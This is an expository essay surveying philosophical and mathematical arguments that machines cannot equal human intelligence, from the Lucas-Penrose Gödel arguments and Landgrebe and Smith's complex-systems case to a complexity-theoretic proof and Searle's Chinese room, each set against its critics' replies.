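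In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested another reply for the mechanist, that each of us may be a consistent machine whose program is so complicated that nobody could work out its Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him find it. But finding the sentence would not be enough, because he would also have to know that the program was consistent. Lucas suggested that we must assume our own consistency to think at all. We may have to assume it, but the assumption could still be false.

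C. H. Whiteley parodied Lucas's argument with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert. Nobody concludes from this that Lucas has an inferior kind of mind, so it is not obvious why a machine's inability to prove its own Gödel sentence should count more heavily against the machine.

### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself drew the more careful conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could ever settle. Philosophers call this Gödel's disjunction. The mind here is idealised, with unlimited time and no slips of attention. Suppose that a machine produces exactly the arithmetical statements that this mind could prove, and that all of them are true. By the incompleteness theorem, there is a true arithmetical statement that the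 machine doesn't produce. The mind can't prove that statement, and it can't prove the negation either, because the negation is false, so whether the statement is true is an absolutely unsolvable problem.

Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he did not think he could prove either. He thought a proof might come once logicians had resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth.

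Koellner, a philosopher at Harvard, checks these arguments in a formal system called EAT. It has the axioms of arithmetic, axioms for truth, and axioms for a symbol K, which stands for "the idealised mind can prove that". The axioms for K are generous to Lucas and Penrose. The idealised mind never errs, knows what it knows, and knows every truth of elementary logic, even those with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. The logician William Reinhardt had shown in the 1980s that EAT proves Gödel's disjunction. He and Timothy Carlson also settled how three versions of mechanism fare when someone adds them to EAT:

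| Version of mechanism | Result | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine has the same mathematical output as the idealised mind. | Consistent with EAT | Reinhardt |
| The idealised mind knows that some machine has the same output as it does. | Consistent with EAT | Carlson |
| There is a particular machine that the idealised mind knows to have the same output. | Contradicts EAT | Reinhardt |

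Someone can know that one ticket in a raffle will win without knowing which one. Similarly, EAT allows the idealised mind to know that it is a Turing machine, as long as it does not know which one. Koellner suspects that people who thought they had refuted mechanism had confused knowing that the mind is some Turing machine with knowing which one it is.

Reinhardt's and Carlson's results show that nobody can refute mechanism from the axioms of EAT, though they don't show that mechanism is true. These axioms seem to include everything that Lucas and the early Penrose assumed, so a successful argument against mechanism would need some further premise.

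### Penrose's second argument

Penrose gave a different argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), which does not require anyone to check that a machine is sound. In this argument, a mathematician supposes that a formal system F captures all her reasoning. She is certain that her reasoning is sound, so she concludes that F is sound, and that F′, which is F plus the statement that F captures all her reasoning, is sound too. The Gödel sentence of F′ must therefore be true, and F′ cannot prove it. But she has just derived this sentence from her supposition. F′ has that supposition as an axiom and includes all her reasoning, so F′ can prove the sentence. This is a contradiction, so no formal system F captures all her reasoning.

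David Chalmers thought the weak point was her certainty that she is sound. That certainty leads to a contradiction even without any assumption about machines, as the sentence "She cannot prove this sentence" shows. If she could prove it, it would be true, because her proofs are sound, and so she could not prove it. She can therefore conclude that she cannot prove it, but that conclusion is the sentence itself, so she has proved it. The logicians John Myhill and Richard Montague published rigorous results of this kind in the early 1960s. If Penrose's assumptions about provability already contradict each other, a contradiction derived from them is no evidence that she isn't a machine.

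Penrose could try to avoid the paradox by restricting his assumptions. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner, 2018) examines the argument in a system called DTK, which separates "determinate" sentences, those that are either true or false, from paradoxical ones. DTK still proves Gödel's disjunction, that either the mind surpasses every machine or some problems are absolutely unsolvable, but Penrose's argument is invalid in it. Koellner also shows that DTK cannot prove or refute either claim in the disjunction, even with stronger principles about provability.

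Koellner objects that two steps of Penrose's argument apply rules to sentences that are not determinate. In *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, Corradini and Galvan (2022) interpret the sentences as being about arithmetic only, which makes the two steps legitimate. They concede that the argument still doesn't show that people can prove arithmetical truths no machine can derive. They conclude instead that if a machine did match the human mind in arithmetic, the mind would know at least one truth outside arithmetic that the machine could not derive.

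A later paper, *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (Corradini and Galvan, 2024), stresses that the mind can differ from a machine without being superior to it. The two cannot coincide in everything, but the machine might be the better mathematician, in which case people could never know that it was consistent. The paper doesn't contradict Koellner's theorem, which concerns arithmetic alone. It also gives Penrose rather little support. DTK adds to arithmetic a vocabulary for truth, determinateness and human knowledge, so the truth that the machine misses belongs to this small area and not to fields such as medicine or military strategy.

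*Proving that the Mind Is Not a Machine?* (Stern 2018) uses a different theory of truth to construct a full proof that the mind is not a machine. The philosopher Tim Maudlin has defended this theory as the right answer to the liar paradox ("This sentence is not true"). However, the theory proves some sentences that it also proves not to be true. It proves that the mind is not a machine, but it cannot prove that this conclusion is true. Few people who doubted Lucas will find this persuasive, and Stern doesn't present it as an unqualified success.

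Others doubt that the question is precise enough for any proof. *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses* (Avron, 2020) rejects even Gödel's disjunction as a mathematical result, because it assumes a well-defined collection of everything humans can prove. Mathematicians have disagreed about what counts as a proof. For most of history they refused to treat infinite collections as finished objects, but most now accept them. Koellner is also sceptical about the idea of an idealised mind, and grants it only to see what follows. Avron's objection weakens Lucas and Penrose's position more than the mechanist's, because Lucas and Penrose claim to have a proof.

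### Non-computable physics in the brain

Penrose thinks the brain is a physical system, so if understanding is not computation, some physical process in the brain must be impossible for any computer to simulate. This amounts to denying the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Ordinary quantum mechanics is computable, so he needs new physics, and he looks for it in how quantum superpositions end.

A particle in a superposition is in a combination of states, such as two positions at once. Penrose proposes that gravity makes a superposition collapse into one definite state, and that the outcome may be non-computable. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggest that the brain uses such collapses in its microtubules, tiny protein tubes that help give cells their shape. On their theory, each collapse produces a moment of consciousness.

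The obvious difficulty is that superpositions are fragile. Collisions and electrical forces from the surroundings quickly destroy them through a process called decoherence, especially somewhere as warm and wet as the brain. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and one in a microtubule about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The brain processes that matter for thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so even the microtubule's superposition would need to last at least ten billion times longer.

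Hameroff and two colleagues, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszyński, replied in 2002 that Tegmark had assumed parts of the microtubule were 24 nanometres apart in the two states, whereas their theory requires a separation about the size of an atomic nucleus. With this and other corrections they got 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still too short. They then conjectured that ordered water and gel around the microtubules might shield them for as long as a tenth of a second, and this is the claim that most needs evidence.

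Experiments since then have not settled the matter. In 2024 a team at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and found that the rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This is some evidence that the gas acts partly on microtubules, but the drug could have the same effect through ordinary chemistry, so the result is not evidence that superpositions last long enough to matter. Physicists working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy looked for the faint radiation that a simple model of gravitational collapse predicts, and in 2020 they reported that they had ruled this model out. Their result does not rule out versions in which collapse gives off no radiation.

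Even long-lasting superpositions would not be enough. Penrose also needs their collapse to be non-computable and the brain to use it for understanding, and nobody has observed either. His main reason for expecting both is the argument from Gödel's theorem. Someone could believe that consciousness depends on quantum effects without accepting that argument. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) lists the quantum view and the Gödel argument as separate objections to conscious digital machines. Chalmers asks why quantum processes in microtubules should give rise to consciousness any more than computations should.

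### What the argument would show about ability and danger

Even if Lucas is right, the limitation he identifies in each machine is very small. Penrose's procedure A cannot certify a particular computation built from A's own program, but nobody needs to settle that computation to run a power station or write a convincing letter. Koellner explicitly sets aside creativity, moral judgement and falling in love, and considers only the mathematical output of an idealised mind. We can't infer from a theorem about that output how well a machine could do anything else.

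What a mind could do in principle also differs from what people ever do. The philosopher David Boyer pointed out that everything a person produces in a lifetime is finite, so some program could produce all of it. Lucas replied that he was concerned with a living person's potential, not a finished record. That reply is reasonable if the question is what the mind is. But a struggle for control involves a finite number of moves in a limited time, and a machine could win without being able to prove every truth that an idealised mathematician could.

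Penrose goes further and regards mathematics as just the clearest case of understanding in general. On his view, a machine without understanding might also lack common sense and fail to make sensible plans. If so, testing actual machines on ordinary tasks should reveal the problem. Gödel's theorem gives no reason to expect such failures, because people make plans without any proof that their reasoning is consistent, and a machine could do the same.

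The argument is not about goals, so it cannot show that a machine would never pursue harmful ones. Corradini and Galvan's result even allows for a machine that surpasses people in mathematics and whose consistency no human could ever know. That result concerns idealised arithmetic, so it is weak grounds for a safety warning, but it offers little reassurance either.

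## The argument that a working model of human intelligence cannot be obtained

Landgrebe and Smith argue that a program could reproduce human intelligence only by following a mathematical model of it, and that nobody will ever have such a model. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics. Unlike Penrose, they do not need new physics to explain how a brain could do what no computer can, because they do not claim that it does anything uncomputable.

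Landgrebe and Smith first made the argument about human dialogue, in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They held that a machine with general intelligence must be able to master dialogue, that no explicit mathematical models of dialogue exist, and that the machine-learning methods used for automatic translation would not work for it. Their 2022 book extended the argument to the whole brain. The second edition, in 2025, applied it to large language models and added a chapter on the limits of physics.

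### From complex systems to impossibility

In the book's foreword, Landgrebe and Smith number their premises. Slightly shortened, they run:

1. A machine with general intelligence would need an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer one is to write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and nerves that produce thought.
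3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. So nobody can emulate it, and artificial general intelligence is impossible.

Proponents of this argument also use it to rule out runaway machine intelligence. They argue that a machine building a cleverer machine would at first need people's help, and that only a machine with general intelligence could persuade people to give it. They also think no machine will ever match the general cognitive performance of a crow.

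The fourth premise uses "complex" in a technical sense. A wristwatch is complicated, but an engineer can predict its behaviour from equations, so in their terms it is a "logic system". Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features that the book ascribes to complex systems, and gives the weather and the stock market as examples. The parts and boundaries of a complex system change over time. Different kinds of part interact in different ways, and several of the basic forces of physics act at once. A supply of energy keeps the system from reaching equilibrium. Its behaviour depends on its surroundings, and tiny initial differences can grow into large ones. The argument in their 2026 paper relies mostly on the seventh feature, non-ergodicity.

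Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three kinds of impossibility. Something is technically impossible if present technology cannot do it, physically impossible if it would break a law of physics, and mathematically impossible if mathematics rules out a solution, as with the halting problem. Their example of technical impossibility was controlled nuclear fusion with a net gain of energy. In December 2022, a few months after their book came out, a laser experiment in California got more energy out of its fuel than the laser beams had put in, though the lasers drew far more from the grid. This result does not affect their conclusion, because they claim mathematical impossibility, which better technology cannot overturn. They compare general intelligence in a machine to perpetual motion.

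### Two averages that can differ

Ergodicity is about two ways of taking an average. If one person rolls a fair die 6,000 times, the average will be close to 3.5. If 6,000 people roll a die once each, the average will be close to 3.5 again. A process is ergodic if the average along a single history, followed for long enough, matches the average over all possible histories. For a quantity X(t) that changes with time:

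lim<sub>T→∞</sub> (1/T) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average over time and the right side is the expected value. In the long run, a molecule in an idealised bottle of still water will spend equal time in any two parts of the bottle that are the same size, so following that molecule would give the same picture as a snapshot of all of them.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters in which the two averages differ. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The expected factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses one has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she started with, a loss of about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

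Suppose everyone starts with $100. After two rounds there are four equally likely results: $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, which matches two rounds of 5% growth, but three in four players have lost money. After a hundred rounds the expected wealth is about $13,150, while a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has about 52 cents. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few enormous winners pull up the average. An adviser who looked only at the average would recommend a gamble that ruins most people who take it.

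### Learning from a past that may not repeat

Machine learning relies on an average too. Let f be a trained model, x an input and y the correct output, and let the loss ℓ be a number for how bad the model's answer f(x) is. The model's average loss on n examples is its empirical risk:

R̂<sub>n</sub>(f) = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> ℓ(f(x<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>)

Its true risk is the expected loss over the whole distribution D from which the cases come:

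R(f) = E<sub>(x,y)∼D</sub>[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Training makes the empirical risk small, in the hope that the true risk will be small too. For example, a model might predict whether tomorrow's demand for electricity will be high or low, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If it gets 50 of 1,000 past days wrong, its empirical risk is 0.05. As long as it hasn't just memorised those days, and future days come from the same distribution, it should keep getting about one day in twenty wrong. But if a pandemic closes offices and people start cooking lunch at home, the new days come from a different distribution. This is called distribution shift, and it means the model's error rate may no longer be close to 0.05.

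Landgrebe and Smith think human beings and their surroundings are complex and non-ergodic, so the situations in which people use a model will always include something that its training data lacked. They therefore think no amount of data can be an adequate sample of intelligent behaviour.

But the gamble shows that non-ergodicity doesn't have to cause distribution shift. The coin's odds are the same in every round. A program that observed a few hundred rounds could work out the odds and the two multipliers, then forecast how wealth would be spread among the players after any number of further rounds, including that most of them would lose. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack this kind of regularity. They may be right, but then the lack of regularity is what prevents a program from learning these systems, and that claim needs a separate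 argument.

Distribution shift doesn't make failure certain either. Learning theory's guarantee applies when the distribution stays fixed, and without it a model may do badly or well. A girl who has learned to add three-digit numbers can add thirty-digit ones she never saw in her lessons, because the same rule works for them. Researchers have to check case by case whether a machine has learned such a rule.

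People also have only one past to learn from. If nothing in it carried over to new situations, experience would be as useless to them as to a machine, and if something does carry over, a machine might learn it too. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", which is what they mean by intelligence. This describes what brains do but doesn't explain why machines can't do it. It also seems to ignore the long preparation brains had through evolution. So the world's unpredictability can't be what separates brains from machines, and the argument has to rest on the difficulty of modelling the brain.

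### Why two theoretical replies leave them unmoved

Some people answer this argument with the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved a version of it in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik and two colleagues. According to the theorem, a neural network with a single layer of nodes between input and output can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy over a bounded range of inputs, if the layer has enough nodes.

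The reason is fairly easy to see for a function of one number. A node with a steep response works like a switch that turns on at a certain input. If one node switches on at 3, and another, whose output is subtracted, switches on at 4, together they produce a block between 3 and 4. Enough narrow blocks of the right heights will closely follow any continuous curve, much as the bars of a histogram do. So if intelligent behaviour is a continuous function from what a person perceives to what she does, some network comes very close to it.

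Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorem but argue that it has three limits. It does not show that training will find the right weights. It covers only a bounded range of inputs, whereas complex systems are open. It also assumes there is a stable function to approximate, which they doubt. The first point is right and the most important. The other two are weaker, because the input can be everything a person has observed so far, as it is for an agent in Legg and Hutter's measure.

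A woman may laugh at a joke the first time and not the second, yet a single function can describe both reactions if its input is her whole history. Eyes and microphones also have a bounded range. But whole histories are enormous inputs, which makes it even harder for training to find the right weights.

The argument from physics has a similar answer. Landgrebe and Smith call the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle a conjecture, and say that simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings that constantly affect them. Nobody could measure all that, which is a good reason not to expect a particle-by-particle copy of a brain. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and could not forecast an open environment. But the original brain can't forecast its environment either.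 If a simulated brain received a person's sights and sounds and reacted as that person would, it would have general intelligence, whether or not anyone could predict what it would do next.

### How good a model has to be

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, objects to the word "impossible" in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* The book examines the available methods and finds each inadequate, but it offers no proof like the one that the halting problem is unsolvable, so later mathematicians might still invent a method that works. The book anticipates this objection, answering that the invention would have to be more far-reaching than the calculus and that Feynman and Heisenberg thought it would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and doubts that hunter-gatherers could have imagined the calculus. He compares the book's argument to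 saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

Rapaport also thinks the book's standard is too high. Under it, self-driving cars must be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers crash, and the cars only need to have fewer serious accidents than people do. People get by with partial models of the world, and might be unable to act at all if they had to take in everything. Human abilities also vary widely, and a machine only has to fall within that range.

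Landgrebe and Smith reply that perfection plays no role in their argument. They say that nobody can model, at any level of exactness, even a parrot that finds food in a situation it has never met. They have a point about the wording, since the book's definition of an "adequate" model, quoted by Simon (2024) in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, only requires the model to be accurate enough for its purpose. But this definition makes their thesis harder to prove, because they have to show that no obtainable model is accurate enough for any of the purposes that matter. The claim about "any level of exactness" is also hard to reconcile with their 2026 paper, where they describe language models as partial models of a complex system that get syntax mostly right.

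Conversation is a good test of the argument because Landgrebe and Smith started there. Their book claimed that nobody could begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. ChatGPT appeared a few months later, and Rapaport thought it arguably did that, though without understanding what it said. Landgrebe and Smith answered that after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the universe, so no training material can cover them. They also denied that chatbots can keep up a conversation that meets people's deeper psychological needs. But their reasoning about numbers would also imply that children can't learn to understand new English sentences, since there are far more possible sentences than anyone could hear in a lifetime, and children do learn this.

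Jonathan Simon, a philosopher in Montreal, asks how well people cope with complex systems. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the market. If coping means doing as well as someone with adequate models of the weather and the market, then people don't cope. If it means muddling through, Simon sees no reason why a computer with rough models couldn't do it too. The authors concede that the argument he attacks is flawed, but say it is his argument, not theirs. This reply seems too quick, because they define general intelligence partly as coping with the problems in the human environment about as well as people do, so they need an account of how well people cope.

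Simon also distinguishes copying a particular brain from making something of the same general kind. A forecaster cannot say exactly where a hurricane will make landfall, but a computer can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, engineers may never be able to replicate a particular person exactly. That matters to people who hope to live on as software, but building a generally intelligent machine doesn't require a replica of anybody. Simon compares this to the drum machines of the 1980s, which musicians used even though they could not capture a human drummer's fine timing.

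His evidence that good approximations are available is weaker. He cites NASA's hitting an asteroid 160 metres across from seven million miles away. But the book already includes the solar system, seen as a set of bodies under gravity, among the few natural systems that equations describe well.

Simon also suggests that digital systems can be complex. In Conway's Game of Life, the cells of a grid live or die by a few fixed rules, but usually the only way to learn what a pattern will do is to run it. Neural networks also change in complex ways during training. The authors reply that producing output like a complex system's does not make something a complex system. Even if they are right, the claim that a computer could do what a mind does depends only on the computer's output. Simon ends his review by saying he is still afraid.

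### Building what nobody can model

Even if nobody will ever have a model of the brain, the conclusion that nobody can build general intelligence still depends on the second premise, that emulating the brain is the only way to build it. To defend that premise, Landgrebe and Smith have to show that neither machines that learn nor machines that work differently from brains could have general intelligence.

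They hold that engineers can meet a set of requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts how the product will behave. Yet by their own account, no mathematical model exists for the way friction on a tyre slows a car or an aeroplane, so engineers test tyres instead. Brewers, too, made beer for thousands of years without knowing that yeast was alive. Engineers treat neural networks much as they treat tyres. They choose a design, data and a loss, let the training procedure find the weights, and test the result, without first writing down a theory of English. The argument is right that the trained network is itself a mathematical model, and the network does depend on regularities in its data. But the impossibility of modelling a brain in advance doesn't settle how far those regularities reach.

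Evolution produced brains without using a model. Proponents of the argument respond that engineers cannot imitate evolution, because nobody can model it either and because a machine's range of possible states is fixed. This is a reason to doubt that anyone will simulate evolution on a computer, but some other search might still find a different route to general intelligence.

Machines that work differently from brains are harder to rule out. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin as saying that we still don't understand feathers, but we can fly. The book accepts that a program can play Go better than any person but doesn't call it intelligent, because it cannot solve kinds of problem it has never met. Its general argument against such machines is that any device people engineer will be a logic system, which cannot run the processes of a complex system. This rules them out only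 if general intelligence has to consist of such processes, and a critic will want an argument that it does.

Their definition of intelligence widens the gap. It comes from the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that an animal behaves intelligently when it responds suitably to a new situation, suddenly and without trial and error. A machine that tried out a million plans in simulation before acting would not count as intelligent under this definition, but its plan might still be better than a person's. Their examples of what machines will never do include looking after small children in a playground and silencing a heckler with a witty reply, but a machine that lacked both skills could still be dangerous. Rapaport makes the same point about a machine that fails to understand a pun.

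The argument still raises a serious doubt about reliability. Landgrebe and Smith ask whether learning systems can acquire models that stay reliable while the world keeps changing, and they are confident that the answer is no. They also concede that flaws in the benchmarks for AI systems do not prove their thesis. Their question is a good one, but answering it requires evidence about actual systems, which a theorem about averages cannot replace.

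### A proof that learning is intractable

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and several colleagues published what they presented as a proof that no one could produce a human-like mind by training a machine on examples of human behaviour. They argue that the task is intractable, meaning that the computing time it needs grows so fast with the size of the problem that no real computer could keep up. They do not object to the idea that thinking is computation, which they consider useful for explaining the mind.

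*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), a reply by the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy, restates the problem they define, "AI-by-Learning". A learner receives a source of samples, each of which pairs a situation with a behaviour, and a whole number K. It has to find a program A, with a description no longer than K, that satisfies this condition for situations s drawn from the distribution D:

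Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> is the set of those that would be suitably human-like in situation s.
- |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| is the chance of choosing a suitable behaviour by blind guessing.
- n is the size of the situation's description.
- ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat guessing. It may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/n<sup>d</sup> for some fixed d.

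The required standard is very low. If 5 of 100 possible responses to a greeting are human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. The learner may fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success is not negligible. If no fast method can meet this standard, then achieving real human-like behaviour looks hopeless.

The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another that is already known to be intractable. The other problem here is "Perfect-vs-Chance", which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara studied in 2022. It also supplies samples and a length limit, together with a promise that one of two things is true: either some short program gets every case right, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to tell which. In outline, the reduction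 goes like this:

1. Suppose that a fast learner for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, and give its samples to the learner as if they were situations and human behaviours.
3. Test the learner's program on fresh samples, and repeat the process enough times to allow for failed attempts.
4. If a program ever clearly beats chance, the "perfect" case is true. If none does, the "chance" case is almost certainly true.

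A fast learner would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, nobody can do that, so no such learner exists. The paper calls this result the Ingenia Theorem.

Guerzhoy objects to the second step's assumption about the data. The samples in a hard instance of Perfect-vs-Chance can come from a very strange distribution that doesn't resemble human behaviour. So the proof shows at most that no fast method can learn from every possible source of samples. Human behaviour is one particular source, and it may be much easier to learn from. Similarly, the halting problem is unsolvable in general but easy in many particular cases.

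A defender could answer that nobody knows what would make human behaviour easier to learn than the worst case, so there is no reason to assume that it is. That is fair, but it replaces a claimed proof of impossibility with a question about who has the burden of proof. The same reasoning would apply to reading handwritten postcodes, with images and digits as the samples. Neural networks learn to read postcodes very well, because real handwriting is nothing like the worst case.

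Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. The first is that someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that the distribution of human behaviour includes the hard cases. The second is that every learning system has inductive biases, built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others. An image-recognition network, for example, may treat a shape the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Biases that suit the data can make learning far easier, and children presumably rely on some when they learn how to behave from a few years of examples. A successful proof would have to show that engineers could not give a machine any bias that would help it enough in learning human behaviour.

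## The argument that programs have no meaning of their own

Landgrebe and Smith doubt that anyone will ever write a program that converses as people do. Searle supposed, for the sake of argument, that someone had written one, and asked whether a computer running it would understand what it said. He was arguing against "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

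### The Chinese room, step by step

Searle had in mind a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer that he didn't, because it contained information about how people behave in restaurants.

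In the Chinese room, the prisoner's first batch of writing is background information of this kind, the second is a story, and the third is a list of questions. He knows none of this. He also gets stories and questions in English. His answers are equally good in both languages, but only in English does he know that he is writing about hamburgers. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese.
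2. The man in the room runs the program, by following its rules.
3. He does not understand any Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle concluded that no program is enough for understanding, since he could follow the rules of any other program with just as little understanding. He argued that a program has only syntax, meaning the shapes of symbols and the rules for arranging them, whereas thoughts also have semantics, meaning they are about something. In an interview with Almond (2009), he summarized this as "syntax is not semantics".

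Fodor's language of thought hypothesis explains how a machine could reason by manipulating symbols according to their shapes, but not what makes the symbol MARY stand for Mary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's example threatens functionalism in general, and the computational theory of mind most of all.

### The systems reply

Some researchers at Berkeley told Searle that the whole system understands Chinese, even if the man doesn't. They argued that the man is only one part of what runs the program, much as a neuron is one part of a brain. The system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols.

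Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, leave the room, and do all the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so the system wouldn't either.

The last step doesn't follow. A woman's immune system may recognise the measles virus forty years after she had the disease, though she couldn't recognise it herself and may not remember being ill. Immune recognition isn't understanding, but the example shows that a person can contain a system with an ability she lacks. Almond pressed Searle on this point. If someone asks the man in English whether he understands Chinese, he says no, but if someone asks in Chinese, the answer is yes. Asking which party he would vote for may also get different answers in the two languages. Perhaps his head contains two minds, neither with access to the other.

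Searle called this a desperate manoeuvre, because the supposed Chinese speaker also has only symbols and rules, with no way to attach meaning to them. But here he is assuming that symbols and rules can't produce meaning, which the thought experiment was supposed to support. Supporters of the systems reply aren't in a much better position. Searle complains that they simply insist that the system understands, and their only evidence is that it gives good answers. I think the example shows that the man doesn't understand Chinese but leaves open whether the system does.

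Almond tells a story that seems to favour Searle. Elizabeth, who believes in strong AI, makes friends in a chat room with Alan, who says he is a program on a university's supercomputer. She finds out that a student called Fred has been inventing him. Alan pleads that he is real anyway, since something in Fred's head produces all of Alan's words. Hardly anyone would accept this. But Fred understands every line he writes for Alan, so we don't need a second mind to explain Alan's good answers. The man in the field gives good answers in Chinese without understanding any of the conversation, so his own understanding can't explain them.

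### The robot reply

Supporters of the robot reply agree that the room understands nothing, but they think this is because it is cut off from the world. If engineers put the same program in a robot with a camera and arms, the robot's symbol for hamburgers would be causally connected to hamburgers, and that connection might give the symbol its meaning. Fodor defended a version of this reply.

As Bishop and Nasuto recount in *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), Searle said that this already gives up the claim that thinking is only symbol manipulation. He also denied that the robot would understand any more than the room did. Suppose the man sits inside the robot. The camera sends him more Chinese symbols, and the symbols he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know where the incoming symbols come from or what the outgoing ones do.

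Searle is right that this reply concedes that the program alone isn't enough. But people who expect thinking machines can accept that, because a robot is also a machine, and a computer still controls it. His other point has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, since the man is not the robot. The brain has no direct contact with the things we see either, and has to work with electrical pulses from the optic nerve. If signals from a camera can't give a symbol meaning, we need to know why signals from a retina can. Searle's answer is that brains have causal powers that produce understanding. That may be so, but the Chinese room doesn't establish what these powers are or whether a robot could have them.

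In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, updates Searle's answer by following a signal through a robot. A sensor turns heat into a voltage, a converter turns the voltage into a number, the program turns that number into other numbers, and motors turn those into movement. The program itself works only on numbers. Lerchner thinks that expecting experience to arise from this process is a mistake, which he calls the transduction fallacy. Yet he agrees that the robot's symbols can refer to things in the world. Such a robot could presumably find a door handle and turn it, whether or not it experiences anything.

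### Is computation in the eye of the beholder?

In 1980 Searle assumed that computers manipulate symbols, but by 1992, in his book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he doubted this. Preston's *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence* reconstructs the new argument. Turing defined computation in terms of symbols such as 0 and 1, but anyone who opens a computer will find only voltages that people treat as 0s and 1s. Unlike mass, which is a physical feature, being a symbol is observer-relative, meaning that something is a symbol only because someone treats it as one, as with money. Since computation consists of operations on symbols, it must be observer-relative too.

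If this is right, scientists could never discover that the brain is a computer, because it would be a computer only if someone chose to interpret it as one. Searle therefore thought the computational theory of mind was too unclear even to be false.

Bishop and Nasuto, who side with Searle, illustrate the point with a simple electronic gate. It has two inputs and one output, which is 5 volts only if both inputs are. The table shows what the gate computes if 5 volts means "true" and what it computes if 0 volts does.

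| Voltages in | Voltage out | If 5 V means true | If 0 V means true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 and 5 | 0 | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 and 0 | 0 | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | true, true → true | false, false → false |

In the third column the output is true only if both inputs are, so the gate computes AND. In the last column it is true if at least one input is, so the same gate computes OR. Nothing in the gate makes one reading more correct than the other. Bishop and Nasuto concede that more complicated circuits have fewer consistent readings.

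Preston thinks that Searle exaggerated a good point. "Pump" isn't a term of physics, but hearts pump blood whether or not anyone regards them as pumps, so a property can be real without being one that physicists study. And a computer in an empty office goes on computing, as long as somebody at some time assigned its voltages to digits. Preston compares this with currency. Whether a piece of paper is money depends on what a central bank once did, but the answer is still objective and doesn't change if a shopkeeper disagrees. He concludes that computers literally compute but that their computing isn't intrinsic to them. He thinks that if scientists start to say that natural systems compute, they will be extending the concept rather than making a discovery.

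This may be a problem for the claim that the mind is computation, but much less so for the claim that a computer could do what a mind does. If someone wires the gate to a lock that opens at 5 volts, the door opens when both inputs are at 5 volts, whatever people call the gate.

### How a rock could run a program

Searle also argued that almost any object implements almost any program. He said the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of movements among its molecules has the same structure as the program. Putnam, by then a critic of functionalism, argued for a similar conclusion in 1988.

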